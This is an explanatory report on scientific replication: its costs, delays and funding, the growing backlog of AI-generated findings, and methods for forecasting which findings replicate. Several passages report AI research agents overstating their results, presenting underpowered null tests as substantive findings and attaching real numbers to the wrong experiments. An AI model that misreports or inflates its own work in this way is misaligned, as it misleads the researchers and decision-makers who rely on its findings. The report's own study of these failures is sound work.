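Both of the newest projects ran years behind schedule. Amaral, Neves and colleagues (2019), in *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, expected results in 2021, but the first came out in April 2025. The Center for Open Science's call for volunteers, *The SCORE Project* (2019), scheduled a year for the first round of replications and reanalyses, ending by June 2020. The main results appeared in 2026, and the replication paper alone spent 13 months at the journal.

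### Where papers dropped out of SCORE

| Stage | Papers | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a claim to test | 3,900 | |
| Eligible for replication | 1,500 | 38% |
| Replication started | 198 | 13% |
| Replication completed | 164 | 83% |

The first drop only reflects the organisers' choice to work with a smaller sample. The big loss came when they tried to match 1,500 papers with researchers who had the skills, equipment, time and interest to repeat them. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the main constraint was whether a replication was feasible with the time and money available. A later review of the unmatched papers included a category for those with no clear obstacle except the project's own capacity.

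SCORE completed 83% of the replications it started, but it counted a replication as started only once a team had begun drafting its preregistration. Many of the difficulties come before that point.

The 13% is also an average of two rounds with very different completion rates. SCORE completed replications for 139 of the 600 papers in its first round (23%) and for only 25 of the 900 in its second (3%). The 23% is probably the better guide to what a well-funded project can achieve when it tries to cover a broad sample.

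The papers that were replicated were not typical of the eligible papers. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed ones, while political science fell from 14% to 9%. Psychologists can often recruit new volunteers for an experiment, but political scientists who study an election can't rerun it. For 66 of the 164 papers, the teams used existing datasets instead of collecting new data. SCORE's results therefore describe findings that someone could afford to repeat, and nobody knows whether the more expensive ones would have replicated more or less often.

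### Why cancer experiments stopped

The cancer project selected 193 experiments to replicate and finished 50. It dropped 83 after corresponding with the original authors, sent plans for 97 to peer review, got 87 approved and started 76.

The papers did not describe any of the 193 experiments completely enough to repeat it. Even one of the better descriptions lacked catalogue numbers for materials and the density of the cells at a crucial step. In the worse cases, the paper omitted how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse, or when they took the measurements. The team also needed the original data to work out how many animals to use, but got none for 68% of the experiments.

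So the replicators had to ask the original authors for help. Errington and colleagues rated these authors as very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For another 32%, the authors gave no useful help or didn't reply, and some questioned the point of replicating. The team asked for special materials, such as a cell line or a strain of mouse, for 136 experiments, and the authors offered to share them for 94.

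Laboratories did not always deliver the materials they offered. One agreed to send a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but after more than a year the two institutions still had not finished the legal agreement, so the replicators remade the plasmid themselves. Delays like this raised costs, and the project cancelled some feasible experiments to pay for others that were further along.

Once experiments began, the biology often differed from what the teams expected. Of the 76 experiments that started, 51 needed changes to a protocol that experts had already approved. In one, the team had to detect tumours in mice by the light that the cancer cells gave off, but it could see no light even though the disease was progressing. It selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find the right timing, and finished the experiment. Another replication required at least 80% of the cells to carry a certain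 gene. The team made several attempts with new cells and new plasmids, but it never reached 80% and stopped.

An abandoned replication has not tested the claim, so a recipient should record the finding as untested, not failed. The reason for stopping can still be informative. If several competent laboratories can't get the cells to behave as the paper describes, it is harder to believe that the original team did.

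An AI research system can avoid much of this waste by recording every catalogue number, cell count and time of measurement as it works, so that nobody has to search old notebooks for them later. A recipient who insists on a complete protocol before accepting a finding could save a replicator months. Special materials are a harder problem because somebody has to store and post them.

### The stages of one replication

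On average, a replication in the cancer project took 197 weeks, or about three years and nine months.

| Stage | Average weeks | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the study and requesting materials | 30 | Complete protocols, public stores of materials, AI drafting |
| Peer review of the plan | 19 | Quicker reviewers, AI checks for simple mistakes |
| Preparing the experiments | 12 | Contracts agreed in advance |
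| Running the experiments | 90 | Fewer failed attempts, more work in parallel |
| Analysing and writing up | 24 | AI can do most of this |
| Peer review of the results | 22 | The recipient can read the results before publication |

If every stage except the experiments took no time, a replication would still take 90 weeks, which is only a little over twice as fast. An AI agent that writes excellent protocols in an hour therefore doesn't shorten a replication much.

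Some of those 90 weeks were avoidable, because they included repeated attempts to get an experiment working. The rest depended on living things. Tumours take weeks to grow in a mouse, and a robot can look after a hundred dishes of cells at once but can't make them divide faster. A trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years. In the memory study, software could write the plan and analyse the scores in an afternoon, but the course would still last four weeks. If the claim were that people remember more a year later, the replication would take over a year.

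Recruitment time varies widely. Researchers can recruit several hundred adults through a survey website in days, while a hospital may see only a few patients a year with a rare disease. More money and more hospitals help, but a study can't enroll more patients than exist and agree to take part.

Errington and colleagues did not time ethics approval separately. In SCORE, every replication went through a local ethics review, and then two US military research offices had to agree to the protocol. AI can fill in the forms, but a committee still has to decide whether the study treats people or animals acceptably, and volunteers still have to consent.

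Some of the best time savings need no new technology. The cancer project hired laboratories through an online marketplace that had already negotiated a standard contract with each one, and received quotes in six days on average. The Brazilian coordinators say they would now let each laboratory run a pilot before finalizing the protocol. They would also assign five or six laboratories to each experiment instead of three, because some always drop out. That would cost more per experiment but may waste less overall, because the project would lose fewer experiments.

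### Prices side by side

The checks in this report can cost thousands of dollars or millions. The Institute for Replication, a nonprofit that mostly rechecks published social science, paid researchers $5,000 per study in its early days (Klemin, 2025, *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust*). The researchers looked for coding errors, tried other analyses and tested the result on other data where they could. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial used to win US approval for a new drug cost $19 million.

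| Check | Approximate cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the code | $365 | The average check at ten leading economics journals |
| Reanalysis by AI agents | $56 | Computing for one paper in Gao and Xiao's multiverse study |
| Reanalysis by people | $5,000 | The Institute for Replication's early fee |
| Survey replication | $2,200 | An illustration: 545 people paid $12 an hour for 20 minutes |
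| Cell or animal replication, common methods | $1,500 | One replication in Brazil, probably without most wages |
| Cell or animal replication, specialised methods | $53,000 | One paper in the cancer project, without most management |
| Clinical trial | $19 million | The median trial behind a new US drug |

These prices are not strictly comparable. The survey figure uses SCORE's median sample size and an invented rate of pay. It omits the website's fee and the researchers' time, which may well cost more than paying the volunteers. A trial of the memory course would also be far cheaper than a drug trial. But one drug trial costs as much as about 50,000 reruns, so it makes sense to run the cheap checks first and drop the findings that fail them badly.

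### Who pays, and why so few people do it

Philanthropists paid for the cancer and Brazilian projects, and a defence agency paid for SCORE. Traditional science funders have mostly not paid for replication. Abel Brodeur, the economist who founded the Institute for Replication, told Klemin that these funders gave the institute's proposals a zero for novelty, which was enough to get them rejected.

Journals often judge papers by their novelty too. The New York Times (2026) describes how the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell repeated an AI study, failed to get the original result, and had the paper rejected because it lacked novelty. An editor who does publish a failed replication may discredit an article in their own journal, and then has to mediate a dispute between the two teams that can last for months. Universities hire and promote people mainly for new discoveries, so a young researcher who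 spends two years on somebody else's experiment takes a risk. The original researchers also have little to gain from helping, which takes time and may embarrass them.

Replication benefits everyone who might have relied on a false result, but few of those people would pay for it themselves. People with large decisions to make are an exception. In 2022 the funder Open Philanthropy hired the Institute for Replication to check the research behind grants it was considering on immigration, public health and telecommunications. The recipient of an AI-generated finding may be in a similar position, and $5,000 or even $50,000 is cheap if millions depend on the answer.

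### New funding in 2025 and 2026

At his confirmation hearing for US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. suggested spending at least 20% of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, on replication. That would be almost $10 billion a year. IFP argues for about 1.4%, or $675 million. It estimates that replicating roughly 9,000 of the 130,000 papers that the NIH funds each year, at $75,000 per replication, would be a better use of money than new research.

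The estimate rests on many uncertain assumptions, including how often researchers would change course after a failed replication. Its author, Jordan Dworkin, also has an interest in the field. Dworkin works for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and recommended its latest grant to the Institute for Replication.

In IFP's calculation, a replication is worth much less if it comes late, because it can't stop people from building on a false result in the meantime. For one fairly influential paper with a 20% chance of being unreliable, a replication three years after publication is worth 36% more than spending the money on new research, but after six years it is worth 29% less. At the cancer project's pace, a replication that began two years after publication would finish just under six years after publication.

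The NIH's efforts are much smaller than either proposal. As of late 2025, it had a replication programme that paid at most $50,000 per study, slightly less than the cancer project's average. The original researchers suggested what to replicate, and they have little reason to nominate findings that other people doubt. A newer Replication Prize is for ideas about what to replicate and how, but doesn't pay for the replications. In April 2026 the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told The New York Times that the agency would identify key ideas in different fields and award grants to replicate them. It was also developing a journal for the results. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH's institutes, called the plans "painfully naïve" and said they would need expensive commitments lasting many years. He also doubted that a new place to publish would persuade universities to reward the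 work.

Brodeur and Barbarioli want the US National Science Foundation to spend $10 million over three years on a "Replication Engine". When an author submitted a paper to a participating journal, AI agents would rerun the code, look for errors and try other analyses, then give each part a green, amber or red badge. The target is 15,000 papers, at about $670 each. That is more than journals now pay for a rerun, but it includes the cost of building the system, and the checks are more extensive. Brodeur has a stake in the proposal because it suggests giving the money to an institution with experience of large-scale replication, and his Institute for Replication is one of the few that would qualify.

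The Replication Engine would collect no new data, so it would test reproducibility and robustness but would not replicate findings in the sense used here. The same $10 million would pay for about 130 laboratory replications at $75,000 each.

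## How fast AI systems produce findings, and the backlog that follows

Producing a finding with AI can now cost much less than testing it. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, reported in 2024 that its AI Scientist could run a small machine learning study and write it up for about $15 of computing. At that price, the $10 million that would pay for about 130 laboratory replications could pay for more than 600,000 AI-written papers. The AI Scientist's papers weren't very good, though, and later systems often cost far more per paper.

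### What the systems produce

At the University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), AI agents choose a question about a government policy, download public data, run the analysis and write the paper without human help. *AI One-Shot Papers* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports a total of 592 papers on 21 March 2026, and *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports 1,000 by 13 April, an increase of about 18 a day. At that rate, APE would take a little over nine days to produce as many papers as SCORE replicated in total. The project warns that nobody has peer-reviewed its papers and that they "should not be used for evidence-based policy making" (quoted in the catalogue entry *Project APE*, 2026).

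The finance researchers Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov were faster still, producing 380 papers in about 12 hours, or one every two minutes. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, they searched company accounts for anything that might predict which shares would do well, and found more than 30,000 candidate signals. After further tests, they kept 95 that looked new. A language model then wrote four papers about each signal, each with a different theory of why it worked.

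A replicator would have only 95 findings to check in those 380 papers, because the four papers on each signal report the same result. The theories came after the results, so a theory's fit with its signal is no evidence for the theory. The strictness of the tests also matters a lot, because even if none of the 30,000 candidates predicted anything, about 1,500 would pass a single test at the 0.05 level. Share prices from after the study would be a good test of the 95 findings, but collecting enough of them could take years.

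Other systems help scientists decide what to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes Co-Scientist, an agent that proposes and ranks hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance, and had not yet published the answer. Within two days, Co-Scientist gave him five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. Penadés could tell that it was right only because the team had already done the laboratory work.

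In another case, Gary Peltz at Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging but weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better. If two of the five drugs worked and both lists were guesses, both successes would be on Co-Scientist's list 30% of the time.

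Edison Scientific, which grew out of the nonprofit FutureHouse, sells an agent called Kosmos. It works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, reads around 1,500 papers and writes a report. A run cost about $200 when Kosmos launched in November 2025.

Growth in ordinary journals and working-paper series has been slower. In June 2026 Goldsmith-Pinkham argued that the number of economics papers had not exploded. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that by September working-paper counts had grown substantially, while growth in conference and journal submissions was less dramatic. Some journals are already struggling. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, quotes a study of the journal *Organization Science* that found large numbers of low-quality AI-written papers were straining its volunteer reviewers.

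Readers often can't tell from a paper how much of the work an AI did. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that a commercial detector found AI-written passages in roughly a quarter of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Only about one NBER paper in twenty discloses AI use, according to *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026). AI-written prose doesn't mean that an AI did the analysis, and detectors make mistakes.

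### How often the findings hold up

Most of the evidence on the reliability of AI-generated findings concerns errors in the papers. It doesn't show how often the findings would replicate.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, who runs APE, used an AI verifier to check 1,000 of the project's papers and found errors in all of them. At least one error was severe in 842 of the papers, and in some cases it invalidated the main result. The Economist reported these figures in an article quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). The Economist also worked with Refine, a company that checks research, to examine 100 papers that the top five economics journals had recently accepted. One in ten contained at least one grave error.

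The gap between 84% and 10% is probably exaggerated. The two exercises used different tools and may have defined a serious error differently. A person also checked the human papers for serious errors, which may have removed some false alarms. The top journals reject most of what they receive, while APE releases everything, including its failures, so a comparison with economists' rejected drafts would be fairer.

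APE's papers also resemble one another. Li (2026) found in *The Ideation Bottleneck* that 74% of 912 APE papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of 41 human papers. This method compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that did not. The comparison is misleading if outcomes in the two groups were already following different trends before the policy. Hundreds of papers written by similar models using the same method may share the same mistake, though a checker who finds it in one paper can look for it in the rest.

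AI research agents may misattribute real results more often than they invent numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine agents on an open benchmark and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real results that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A checker that only searches the agent's files for a number will therefore approve almost all of them. A stricter program that traced each number to its source was nearly always right when it approved a claim. But it also failed to approve many traceable claims, so a lack of approval was not evidence of a mistake.

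Experts have rated Kosmos more favourably. For *Kosmos* (2025), by Mitchener and colleagues, outside scientists judged 79.4% of 102 statements from the system's reports to be accurate. They confirmed about 86% of the statements about data and 82% of those about the literature, but only 58% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation. The 58% figure matters most here because a report's main finding is usually an interpretation.

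An AI system can also do accurate work that is barely relevant to the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. The original authors graded the resulting papers as conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

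The agent had done all the engineering without help. But it tested its ideas on small datasets that it had assembled by hand or generated artificially, found nothing, and presented this as a substantive result, although the tests had too little power to show much. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems along the way, but the agent usually responded by adding caveats, and it finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but a second run with a different model had nearly all the same faults, which rerunning the code would not have revealed.

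Epoch AI, a research group, reported a similar problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two models tried to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results.

Passing peer review offers little reassurance. Sakana submitted three papers by a newer version of the AI Scientist for blind review at a 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed in advance. Sakana disclosed all three submissions, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could submit many papers and mention only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that a different committee would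 have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### The backlog in numbers

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 findings a year and the people who rely on it can pay for 25 replications. After a year, 97.5% of the findings are unchecked. If output doubles every year and the number of replications stays the same, the backlog grows quickly:

| Year | New findings | Replications | Unchecked so far | Share checked so far |
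|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 25 | 975 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 25 | 2,950 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 25 | 6,925 | 1.1% |

After three years, there would be 7,000 findings and 75 replications. If replication capacity also doubled every year, the share of findings replicated would stay at 2.5%, leaving 6,825 unchecked after three years. Capacity has to grow faster than output to clear the backlog. If it tripled every year while output doubled, replicators would clear the backlog in the eleventh year, when capacity would be nearly 1.5 million replications a year.

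These numbers are invented, but the 1,000 is modest, since APE passed it within months. The calculation ignores that some findings are more worth testing than others. It also counts findings separately even when several are really the same one, as with the finance papers.

### Building on unchecked results

An unchecked finding does little harm until later studies rely on it. If a study's conclusion depends on three earlier findings, each with an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 51%. With five such findings, the chance falls to 33%.

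The problem can compound when AI systems build on the work of earlier systems. Suppose every new study depends on two findings from the previous generation and has a 90% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake of its own. If *q* is the share of sound findings in one generation, the share in the next is 0.9 × *q*². The third column below shows the results if replicators remove half of the false findings in each generation before anyone builds on them.

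| Generation | Sound, with no replication | Sound, with half of the false findings removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 73% | 81% |
| 3 | 48% | 72% |
| 4 | 21% | 63% |

Replicating a random 1% of each generation would leave the last figure in the middle column at 21%.

Real research is less fragile than this. Many papers cite earlier results without depending on them, and later work often exposes a false result by accident. If a chemist tries to make a new compound by a reaction that doesn't work, there will be no compound. But these accidental checks require testing something in the world. An AI system that assumes a false result is true and then analyses another public dataset may never find anything that contradicts it.

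If one model produced all three of the earlier findings, they may share errors, so they are more likely to be all true or all false. The chance that all three hold is then higher than 51%, but someone who finds that one is false should start to doubt the other two.

### Whether the gap will close

The researchers interviewed for *Conjecture Machines* think that ideas are becoming easy to generate while tests remain slow and expensive, and that the gap is widening in most fields. Google DeepMind wants governments to spend more on laboratories, including automated ones, where scientists can test AI-generated ideas. It makes Co-Scientist and would benefit from that spending, but the need for more testing capacity is hard to dispute.

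Others expect AI to do much of the checking as well. Brodeur and Barbarioli's proposed Replication Engine is based on this hope, and there is good evidence for part of it. Schwartz and colleagues' AI workflow processed thousands of packages, far more than any team of people has. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could take up a lot of a human checker's time.

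These tools can shrink the backlog by removing findings with obvious faults, but they don't supply new data. The word "replication" can mislead here. Claude carried out Wallsten's study of research assistants, and ChatGPT ran what the paper calls an independent replication. But the study already covered every NBER working paper from 2018 to October 2026, so there was hardly any new data to test it on. A second model's agreement is useful evidence that the first one read the papers correctly.

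Faster checking can also add to the backlog. The same workflow that looked for discrepancies in economics articles went on to develop extensions of the analysis in 923 of them, and someone will have to decide whether to believe those extensions too.

The backlog may be less worrying than it looks, because science has always left most findings unreplicated. In 2012 the psychologist Matthew Makel and colleagues estimated that 1.07% of articles in psychology journals since 1900 were replications, which happens to be the same rate as 75 replications for 7,000 findings. Psychology carried on at that rate for a century. Most papers had few readers, and researchers could concentrate on the claims that others wanted to use.

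Psychology is an awkward example for this argument, though, because many of its well-known findings failed to replicate. The old arrangement also depended on papers being slow to write. A psychologist who published three studies a year had a reputation to protect, and colleagues had time to read the work and judge the laboratory. Nobody has time to read and judge 18 papers a day from one source. Still, the relaxed view is right that the share of unchecked findings is a poor measure of harm. A backlog of 6,925 papers that nobody uses matters less than one false finding behind a medical guideline, which is a reason to choose carefully what to replicate.

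### Where checking can keep up

The backlog depends on how much it costs to test a finding compared with producing one. In much of machine learning the two costs are similar, and testing doesn't require growing cells or recruiting patients. If an AI system spends $500 on computing to show that one training method beats another, someone else can repeat the comparison with new random seeds and a fresh benchmark for about the same amount. A developer who can afford to produce 1,000 such findings can test all of them by doubling the budget.

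Very few organisations could replicate work on the largest AI models, because these models cost so much to train. Replication also requires the original code, which is often incomplete, as Iversen's audit showed. Testing claims about how AI affects its users requires human volunteers, so it takes as long as testing any other finding about people.

The gap between producing findings and checking them is smallest in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof in minutes. But Thang Luong, who led work on an AI mathematician at Google DeepMind, worries about "proof indigestion", in which proofs arrive faster than people can review them.

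Research on public data, such as APE's, falls in between. An economist can rerun one of APE's papers in an afternoon, but if the paper is about a law that only one state has passed, a real replication may have to wait until another state passes a similar one.

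## Choosing which findings to replicate

If an AI system produces 1,000 findings a year and the people who rely on it can pay for only 25 replications, someone has to choose which 25 findings to replicate. Choosing at random would waste most of the money, because nobody will ever use most of the findings. A better choice requires estimating how much depends on each finding and how likely it is to be false. The first is usually easier to estimate.

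### Replicating only what people want to use

In 2020 the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer used a simulation to test whether scientists should replicate every finding before publishing it. Their simulated researchers ran 100 experiments, about 9% of which tested a real effect. An experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that was real and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there was none, so the 100 experiments typically gave about 12 significant results, of which 7 were true.

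Under one policy, the researchers replicated all 12 before publishing any. Under the other, they published all 12 and then replicated mainly those that attracted unusual interest, roughly the top tenth by citations. They found the same number of true and interesting effects under both policies, but replicating everything first took about ten more experiments, or around 10% of the total effort. When a very good theory guided the search, more of the first results were significant, and the extra effort rose to nearly 40%.

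Lewandowsky's summary, *Solving the replication crisis by replicating less*, says this follows inevitably from one assumption, that the scientific community doesn't find every published result interesting. That assumption is hard to dispute. A 2020 post on the blog Replication Index, *Robust Science with Low Replicability?*, still expressed surprise at the suggestion that a field could be robust when only 25% of its findings replicate, as in social psychology. About half of the first results in the simulated field would have replicated, a higher rate than in social psychology.

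Other assumptions in the simulation matter more for AI-generated findings. One is that an unreplicated finding is harmless, but people may act on it anyway. Lewandowsky and Oberauer recognised this problem and suggested publishing new findings provisionally, with a ban of perhaps a year on citing them or reporting them in the news. The ban would not serve its purpose if an AI system based its next study on a finding the same day.

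The simulation also assumes that the first experiments happened. In a variation, Lewandowsky and Oberauer declared every first result significant whatever the data showed, as an extreme fraudster might. The honest replications then required more work and let through more false findings, because each false finding tested has a small chance of passing by luck. So a recipient who suspects that results were made up should check provenance before choosing what to replicate.

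### Replication value

*Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2023) defines a study's replication value as the usefulness of repeating it, which depends on how important the study is and how uncertain its findings are. Replication value is low for a trivial claim, even one that is probably false, and for an important claim that nobody has reason to doubt.

Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, turn this into a formula that anyone can calculate from public information:

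replication value = citations / (age in years + 1) × 1 / √(sample size)

The first part is roughly citations per year and represents importance. The second part represents uncertainty and shrinks as the sample grows. A five-year-old paper with 60 citations and 100 participants scores 60/6 × 1/10 = 1. A nine-year-old paper with 200 citations and 1,600 participants scores 200/10 × 1/40 = 0.5, so the first paper takes priority even though researchers cite the second paper twice as often.

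The formula doesn't work for new findings from an AI system. Nobody has cited them yet, so all 1,000 have a replication value of zero and tie for last place. By the time citations accumulated, other researchers would already have relied on the findings. AI systems can also write papers that cite one another, which would raise the scores of findings that no person uses.

Sample size is not a much better measure of uncertainty, since an agent can easily download a million public records or fabricate data for 10,000 volunteers.

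Isager and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that citations are a poor measure of clinical or social impact and that sample size does not reflect the quality of the design. They recommend the formula only for shortening a long list before someone examines the candidates in detail. Bekkers, in *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, would choose by the claim's impact on society, how severe the original test was, and how much we would learn from a replication. These criteria suit AI-generated findings better because someone can judge them as soon as a finding appears, but doing so takes more work than looking up a citation count and a sample size.

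### A decision calculation

A recipient with a decision to make can estimate the stakes directly. Multiplying the chance that a finding is false by the loss from acting on it gives the expected loss that a replication could prevent. Dividing this by the cost of the replication gives a ratio for ranking the candidates. The three findings below are invented examples.

| Finding | Chance it is false | Money riding on it | Expected loss avoided | Cost of replication | Ratio |
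|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $10 million | $3 million | $100,000 | 30 |
| B | 60% | $50,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | 6 |
| C | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | $2 million | 1.25 |

A comes first, even though B is twice as likely to be false and five times as much money depends on C. All three ratios are above 1, so each replication should save more than it costs.

The order can change completely if the probabilities are wrong. If the chance of being false is really 3% for A and 30% for C, A's ratio falls to 3, C's rises to 7.5, and the right order becomes C, B, A.

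This problem doesn't affect every comparison. Even if B were certainly false, its ratio would be only 10, so A outranks it whenever A has more than a 10% chance of being false. C's ratio can't exceed 25, so A also outranks C if the 30% for A is correct. A recipient can calculate these maximum ratios before asking anyone for a probability, and may find that the uncertain probabilities don't affect the choice.

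Ranking by ratio works best when the budget covers many small replications. Someone with exactly $2.1 million could pay for A and C and avoid an expected $5.5 million in losses. Paying for A and B would avoid only $3.03 million and leave nearly $2 million unspent. Unless that money has another good use, C is the better second choice despite its lower ratio.

The stakes should include only decisions that are still open. If the recipient has already spent $8 million of the $10 million that depends on A and can't recover it, a replication can protect only the remaining $2 million, and A's ratio falls to 6.

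The calculation also assumes that a replication always gives the right answer. Suppose it has 90% power and a false finding has a 2.5% chance of passing. Among 1,000 findings like C, 950 are true, and 95 of those will fail by chance. The other 50 are false, and about 49 of them will fail. About two-thirds of the failures would therefore be true findings, so a recipient whose replication of C fails should consider a second one before abandoning the finding.

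### How well people predict replications

The calculation requires the chance that a finding is false, but most forecasters estimate the chance that a replication will fail, which can be very different. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimate that a result in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has a 25% chance of succeeding in a replication of the same size. But they estimate only a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero, which they define as too small for such a replication to have even a 5% chance of detecting it. Most of the failures would come from real effects that the study was too small to detect reliably. Using 75% instead of 16% in the decision calculation would inflate the ratio almost fivefold.

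Prediction markets are one of the main ways to collect forecasts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if a study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract sells for 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of replication at about 70%.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, gave each trader $50 to bet on replications of well-known psychology studies. The market predicted that 70% would replicate and a survey of the same people predicted 65%, but only 57% did. Outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with survey forecasts, though both figures are very uncertain with only 28 studies. In pooled data from earlier markets, the correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.58, and traders overestimated the success rate by 14 percentage points.

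These results illustrate two separate qualities of a forecast. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match how often findings replicate, so about 70 of every 100 findings given a 70% chance replicate. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the findings that replicate than to those that don't. A forecaster who gives every finding a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half of them replicate, but the forecasts don't help in choosing between them.

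The Brier score, which measures both qualities, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the study replicates and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

SCORE ran the largest test of human forecasts, covering 3,000 papers across two methods. One group of participants traded in markets, and another discussed each claim in small groups using a structured procedure. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) reports that the markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. The Center for Open Science gives higher figures, 78% and 76%, using the measure on which each method did best. The paper's figures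 come from just 37 replications, so the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. Both methods beat chance but would still misjudge about a quarter of the findings.

The p-value may already contain much of what forecasters know. Vu and Faridani built a formula that estimates how often published findings with a given p-value replicate. On 70 studies, it had a Brier score of 0.216, against 0.220 for the prediction markets (lower is better). That difference is tiny, and the markets did better in one of the three fields, but the formula takes almost no effort to use. For a psychology result with a p-value of 0.05, it gives a 22% chance of success in a replication of the same size. The memory study, with a p-value of 0.048, would have about the same chance.

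The formula is based on papers by human researchers, so before using it on an AI system's p-value, the recipient should check the log for how many analyses the system tried.

### How well machines predict replications

Automated replication forecasts would be quick enough to cover every AI-generated finding. Early attempts looked promising. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on four large replication projects and tested them on studies held back from the same projects. Predicting whether new claims from other sources will replicate has been harder.

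SCORE funded three AI systems for this purpose. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems partly matched the pattern of human experts' judgements but couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The Center for Open Science then ran a three-round public competition. Teams received each claim with its main statistics and scored it from 0 to 1.

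| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat a constant forecast of 0.5 | Claims that replicated | Gap between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 55% | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 46% | 32 points |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that every team in the first round would have done better by answering 50% each time. The organisers then released the outcomes for training, and the forecasts improved a lot. In the third round, 61% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated ones, a useful difference for someone deciding which claims to check first. These figures overstate the forecasts' accuracy a little, though, because they use each team's best set of forecasts, which nobody could have identified in advance.

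The third round also shows that predictions can go wrong when the findings come from a different source. Its claims came from health behaviour research, while those in the first two rounds came from SCORE. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams were too optimistic because they had grown used to a replication rate above 50%. AI-generated findings could differ from SCORE's papers much more than health research does, and nobody knows their replication rate. The Center wants automated methods to score below 0.20 consistently before it considers them a workable way to evaluate research.

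People and machines can also forecast replication together. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let human volunteers trade against software agents trained on 402 earlier replications. The mixed markets did at least as well as agent-only markets in four of six fields, but each field had only five test claims.

General-purpose language models can rank hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities are unreliable. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 6,000 biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. The models saw results from up to 16 other experiments and estimated the chance that a direct test supported the hypothesis. Claude Opus 5 rated a supported hypothesis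 above an unsupported one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74% of the time. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than that of always answering 50%.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller model on the outcomes of tens of thousands of similar tests. The best version ranked 82% of pairs correctly and had a Brier score of 0.177. The trained model was also about 2.5 times as efficient as the best general-purpose model at choosing which experiment to run next. But when they trained it on two kinds of biological data and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed reasonable while it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. Most of the team works for Edison Scientific, which makes Kosmos and would benefit from a good forecaster.

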